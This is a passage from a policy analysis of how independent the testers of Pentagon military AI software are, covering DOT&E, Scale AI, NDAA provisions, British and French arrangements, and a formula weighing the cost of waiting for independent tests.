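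The arrangement gives the services access to scarce skills without a new competition every time. But an office that needs a good result can choose the most accommodating of 79 testers, all of whom want more orders. Even testers who are independent of the vendor may therefore depend on the customer. The Pentagon could largely fix this by having a central office assign testers at random and pay them. The Army's Project Linchpin has a similar weakness because it buys both the tools and the tests. GAO lists a contract for test services among the project's purchases.

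Scale AI is in the most awkward position. In February 2024 the CDAO hired the company to develop a framework for testing language models. A year later, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype that uses AI agents for military planning. Scale had helped to design tests for the kind of software it was about to sell. In June 2025 Meta, which also develops language models, bought 49 per cent of the company. Scale's engineers probably know as much about evaluating these models as anyone the Pentagon could hire, and a good framework is still useful if a vendor wrote it. But if Scale wrote the scenarios, it should not compete on them, and officials should keep the final test questions from it.

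### Six criteria

An evaluator's ability to resist pressure depends on who appoints and funds it, who holds the test data, and whether it has the expertise to recognize a bad result. It also depends on whether the evaluator can test the version that troops will get, must publish its findings or report them to Congress, and can stop a system from being fielded. The table applies these criteria to the arrangements available in the United States.

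| Evaluator | Appointed and funded by | Holds the test data | Tests the delivered version | Must publish or tell Congress | Can stop fielding | AI expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | President and Senate; Congress funds it | Has access, but others collect it | Yes, in operational tests | Yes | Can hold up full production of major programmes | Thin since the cuts |
| Service test agencies | The service that is buying | Usually | Yes, in operational tests | Mostly through DOT&E | No | Uneven |
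| Government laboratories and research centres | The agency that sponsors the work | Often | If the programme provides it | No | No | Strong |
| Contractors hired as testers | Usually the office that is buying | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No | No | Often strong |
| NGA accreditation | The NGA | Could, if it builds a secret set | Only the version submitted | No | No public rule says so | Strong on imagery |
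| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Its own tests | Usually the commercial version | No | No | Strong on language models, limited on warfare |
| Trials between vendors | The office that is buying | The office that is buying | Yes, at the time of the trial | No | In effect, by not buying | Depends on the office |

DOT&E has the best formal protection, but an official without Senate confirmation was performing the director's duties when the office published its latest annual report, and such an official is easier to replace. The staff cuts also removed much of the office's expertise, and it had been slow to learn about AI. The National Academies noted that by December 2022, more than five years after Maven began, DOT&E had issued no templates or best practices for testing AI. It issued its manual two years later. According to GAO, the office was analysing its workforce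 and workload in June 2026 in response to an inquiry from Congress. The larger problem is that DOT&E can hold up only programmes that the law classes as major, and decision-support AI usually falls outside that class.

**Service test agencies** test the delivered system with real troops, which few other evaluators do, but they answer to the leaders who want it. The dispute over the Army test command's rewritten report on Palantir's software is a good reason to require each agency to keep every version of a report and explain the changes, which would cost almost nothing. In 2022 the Air Force made the commander of a test group its chief of AI testing, but the National Academies found that the job lacked the authority to change how the service tests. They recommended a senior official who would report to the secretary of the air force and have the money and power to act. That official would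 be outside the chain that buys the equipment but would still work for a secretary who wants it fielded.

**Government laboratories and federally funded research centres** have the best mix of skill and impartiality. Federal rules require the research centres to be free of conflicts of interest and generally forbid them to compete with companies. They can also build prototypes to check vendors' products against. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a system that estimates what weather radar would show in places without radar, then handed it to a company to turn into an operational product. The company used the laboratory's prototype as a reference to check its own version. A buyer with a working prototype does not have to rely on a vendor's claims about what is possible, although a laboratory might treat any departure from its own design as a mistake.

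These centres are vulnerable through their funding, because the sponsor decides what they study and can stop paying. The 2025 order halting DOT&E's support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses demonstrated that officials can stop such an evaluator's work within days, though nobody has shown that the order targeted a particular finding.

**Accreditation** resists sales pressure well if it ends in a score on secret government images, because a score is harder to negotiate than a review of procedures. The NGA knows imagery and has no product to sell, so it is a reasonable judge of outside companies. It is a poor judge of its own Maven models, so the Pentagon should have someone else evaluate those. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are asking industry for a tool to test AI models, including agents, against benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's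 *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Companies can safely build the software that runs the tests, but officials should write the questions and hold the answers. Otherwise, the company that wins the contract will know the tests its competitors have to take.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, works with companies and agencies to evaluate the security of commercial models and develop methods that others can use, according to GAO. The Pentagon does not control the center's budget or need its approval, which makes it unusually hard for a programme office to pressure. However, companies cooperate with it voluntarily, and its department also promotes American industry. In September 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but a critical report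 on one of the Pentagon's own suppliers would be stronger evidence of its independence. Its security tests also don't measure what most commanders need to know, since a model can resist hackers and still recommend an unworkable river crossing.

**Trials between vendors** make some use of sales pressure, because each company will gladly point out flaws in a rival's result. They also take place at the only time when the buyer can easily decline to buy. GAO reports that officials planning the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle turned down a proposal for AI targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. They could refuse because no unit depended on the software yet. But every bidder benefits from an easy test, so none will complain that the images are too clear. A trial also shows only which product is best, and all of them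 may be worse than the staff they would replace, so buyers should enter a human team as a competitor.

None of these evaluators does well on all six criteria, but their strengths could be combined. A research centre could score the software on images that the government holds, with DOT&E paying for the work and reporting the result to Congress. The programme office would then control neither the tester's income nor the report. This would require restoring some of DOT&E's budget. The service would still decide whether to field the software, as it should, because commanders are responsible for the consequences of waiting as well as of acting.

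### Britain and France

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive better known as JSP 936, sets Britain's rules for military AI from planning to use. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI. Each system therefore has a named person accountable for it, which the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets do not provide. But the organisation that wants the system also appoints the officer, and nobody outside the ministry can stop fielding. Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E, which has its own duty to report operational test results to the legislature. The National Audit Office can investigate a programme for Parliament, but usually after the money has been spent.

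Britain has also gone further than the United States in contracting out its testing. In 2001 it split its defence research agency in two. One part became QinetiQ, a company that now runs many of the ministry's test sites under a long-term contract from 2003 and also sells the ministry technology and advice. The other part, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, stayed in government to do the work that ministers thought a company should not do. The laboratory is the obvious choice to hold secret test data for decision-support AI. QinetiQ's engineers may be just as capable, but the company has a commercial interest in keeping the ministry as a customer.

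France relies on one strong agency, the DGA, which buys defence equipment and tests it with its own engineers and test centres. The DGA scores highly on expertise, data and access to the delivered version, and its engineers are much less likely than staff in a small programme office to be swayed by a good sales pitch. But because it is also the buyer, it is exposed to the buyer's pressure. Competition between suppliers does not always last. For Artemis, a military data-processing system, the DGA paid three industrial teams to develop rival proposals, but Atos and Thales, which had been in different teams, later formed a joint company to build it.

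The comparison suggests that an office can be good at resisting pressure from sellers without being any better at resisting pressure from its own ministry. France has largely dealt with pressure from sellers. The United States designed DOT&E to withstand pressure from inside the defence department, but later cut the office back.

### What Congress has ordered

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 created the team that is to write the Pentagon's standards for AI performance and testing. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The timetable is slow by the standards of software:

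| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and hand its duties to a successor |

A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and is tied to an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies. This definition is the law's most promising feature because it covers software that does not count as a major programme under the rules that trigger DOT&E's powers.

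The team does poorly on the six criteria. The chief digital and AI officer heads it, and that officer's office runs the Maven Smart System programme, so it would help to judge its own purchase. The listed members include information officers, AI officers and the services' acquisition chiefs, but not DOT&E or the service test agencies. The defence secretary may add others. Congress also told the team to enable the "rapid development or procurement" of AI models, so the same people have to assess the software and speed up its delivery. The secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each of the first four milestones, but only on progress. The law does not require anyone to publish a score, keep test data from vendors or hold back a system that fails.

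The Pentagon is allowed to use assessments by other agencies, which could bring in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The defence secretary could improve the team considerably without new legislation by adding DOT&E and letting it choose the test data.

Other sections require each intelligence agency, including the NGA, to track the efficacy and safety of its AI, and require the intelligence community to set risk-based testing standards for common uses, according to Lawfare. These requirements partly fill the gap left by the White House buying rules, which exempt the NGA's Maven models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that the act does not address surveillance and targeting tools that companies own and the Pentagon rents, such as the Maven Smart System. Evaluators can test a rented system only as its licence allows.

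The fiscal 2027 bill goes further in some respects. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A House subcommittee's May text contained three relevant sections (House Armed Services Committee, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*), but these may have changed since.

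Section 1513, the most important provision, would make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons and extend its rules to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The text covers planning, target development and engagement recommendations, which describes decision-support AI almost exactly. The new policy would have to require operational testing in proportion to the risk, records that auditors can trace, and regular reviews of approved systems. The secretary would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended. No current rule gives Congress such a list. However, the section doesn't name an independent tester or require the department to suspend any system in use while it writes the policy.

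Section 1501 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, including cases where a system's performance seriously degrades in realistic conditions. The programme is a good idea, but it may miss cases where staff wrongly believe that software checks its own data, as some reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. The software may be working as designed in such cases, so an official could decide that no AI incident occurred.

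By contrast, Section 1512 would write into law a goal of putting new models on the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would have to comply with existing test rules and keep a register of each model's versions and performance. But the CDAO would have to measure only how long approval and deployment take, and report each year on progress towards the 30-day goal. Officials tend to improve the numbers Congress asks for, so also requiring the share of models with an independent test result would give them a reason to raise it.

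The bill the full committee reported in June also has a section on deputy directors of operational test and evaluation (BillSponsor, 2026). The 2025 reorganisation abolished DOT&E's senior deputy posts, so Congress may be planning to restore them. Deputies would help an office that has lost most of its analysts, but it needs the analysts more.

### What independence costs in a war

Officers who want the software immediately have a serious objection to outside testing. Outside testers may face an inquiry if they pass a bad product, but nobody holds them responsible when soldiers die waiting for a good one. Testers also feel less urgency the further they are from the unit. They may misjudge what users need, and an enemy can change its camouflage before they finish their report. These officers conclude that the people whose lives depend on the software are its best judges, and that independent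 testing is practical only in peacetime.

The argument is right about the incentives, but collecting and labelling images takes most of the time in a test, whether or not the testers are independent. The National Academies report that Maven's own testers got faster with practice, and that later versions of a model usually needed shorter tests than the first few updates.

The earlier rule for deciding whether to test before fielding, based on the chance of a serious flaw (*p*), the monthly harm (*c*) and benefit (*b*), and the months users would need to notice the flaw (*d*), can put a price on independence. Let *q* be the extra chance that an independent tester finds the flaw, compared with a pliable one, and let *t* now be the extra months that the independent test takes. Independence is worth the wait when

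*p* × *c* × *d* × *q* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*.

The strict tester above catches 95 per cent of flawed products and the pliable one catches half, so *q* is 0.45. If one product in five is flawed and users would need a year to notice, an extra two weeks is worthwhile if the monthly harm exceeds about 37 per cent of the monthly benefit. An extra six months is worthwhile only if the harm is more than four times the benefit. A commander should therefore usually accept a short delay for an independent result, but not a long one.

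Waiting does even less harm with updates, because the unit can keep using the version it has. Maven's users went without a better model for a time, but they avoided a worse one. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. That will happen when the failures are visible. If they are hidden, operators may go on trusting the model, which is more dangerous.

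The objection holds when there is no existing alternative, as when current tools cannot detect a new type of attack at all, or when a brigade has trained a model in the field for a vehicle it first saw the day before. A commander in that position should be able to field untested software and say so in writing. Testers can then go to the unit and collect data while the software is in use.

For everything else, the department could give independent testers a deadline, such as two weeks for a new version. If they miss it, the commander may field the software with "no independent result" on its record. The two weeks should start only when the vendor hands over a working copy. Otherwise, a vendor with a weak product could withhold it until the deadline passed.
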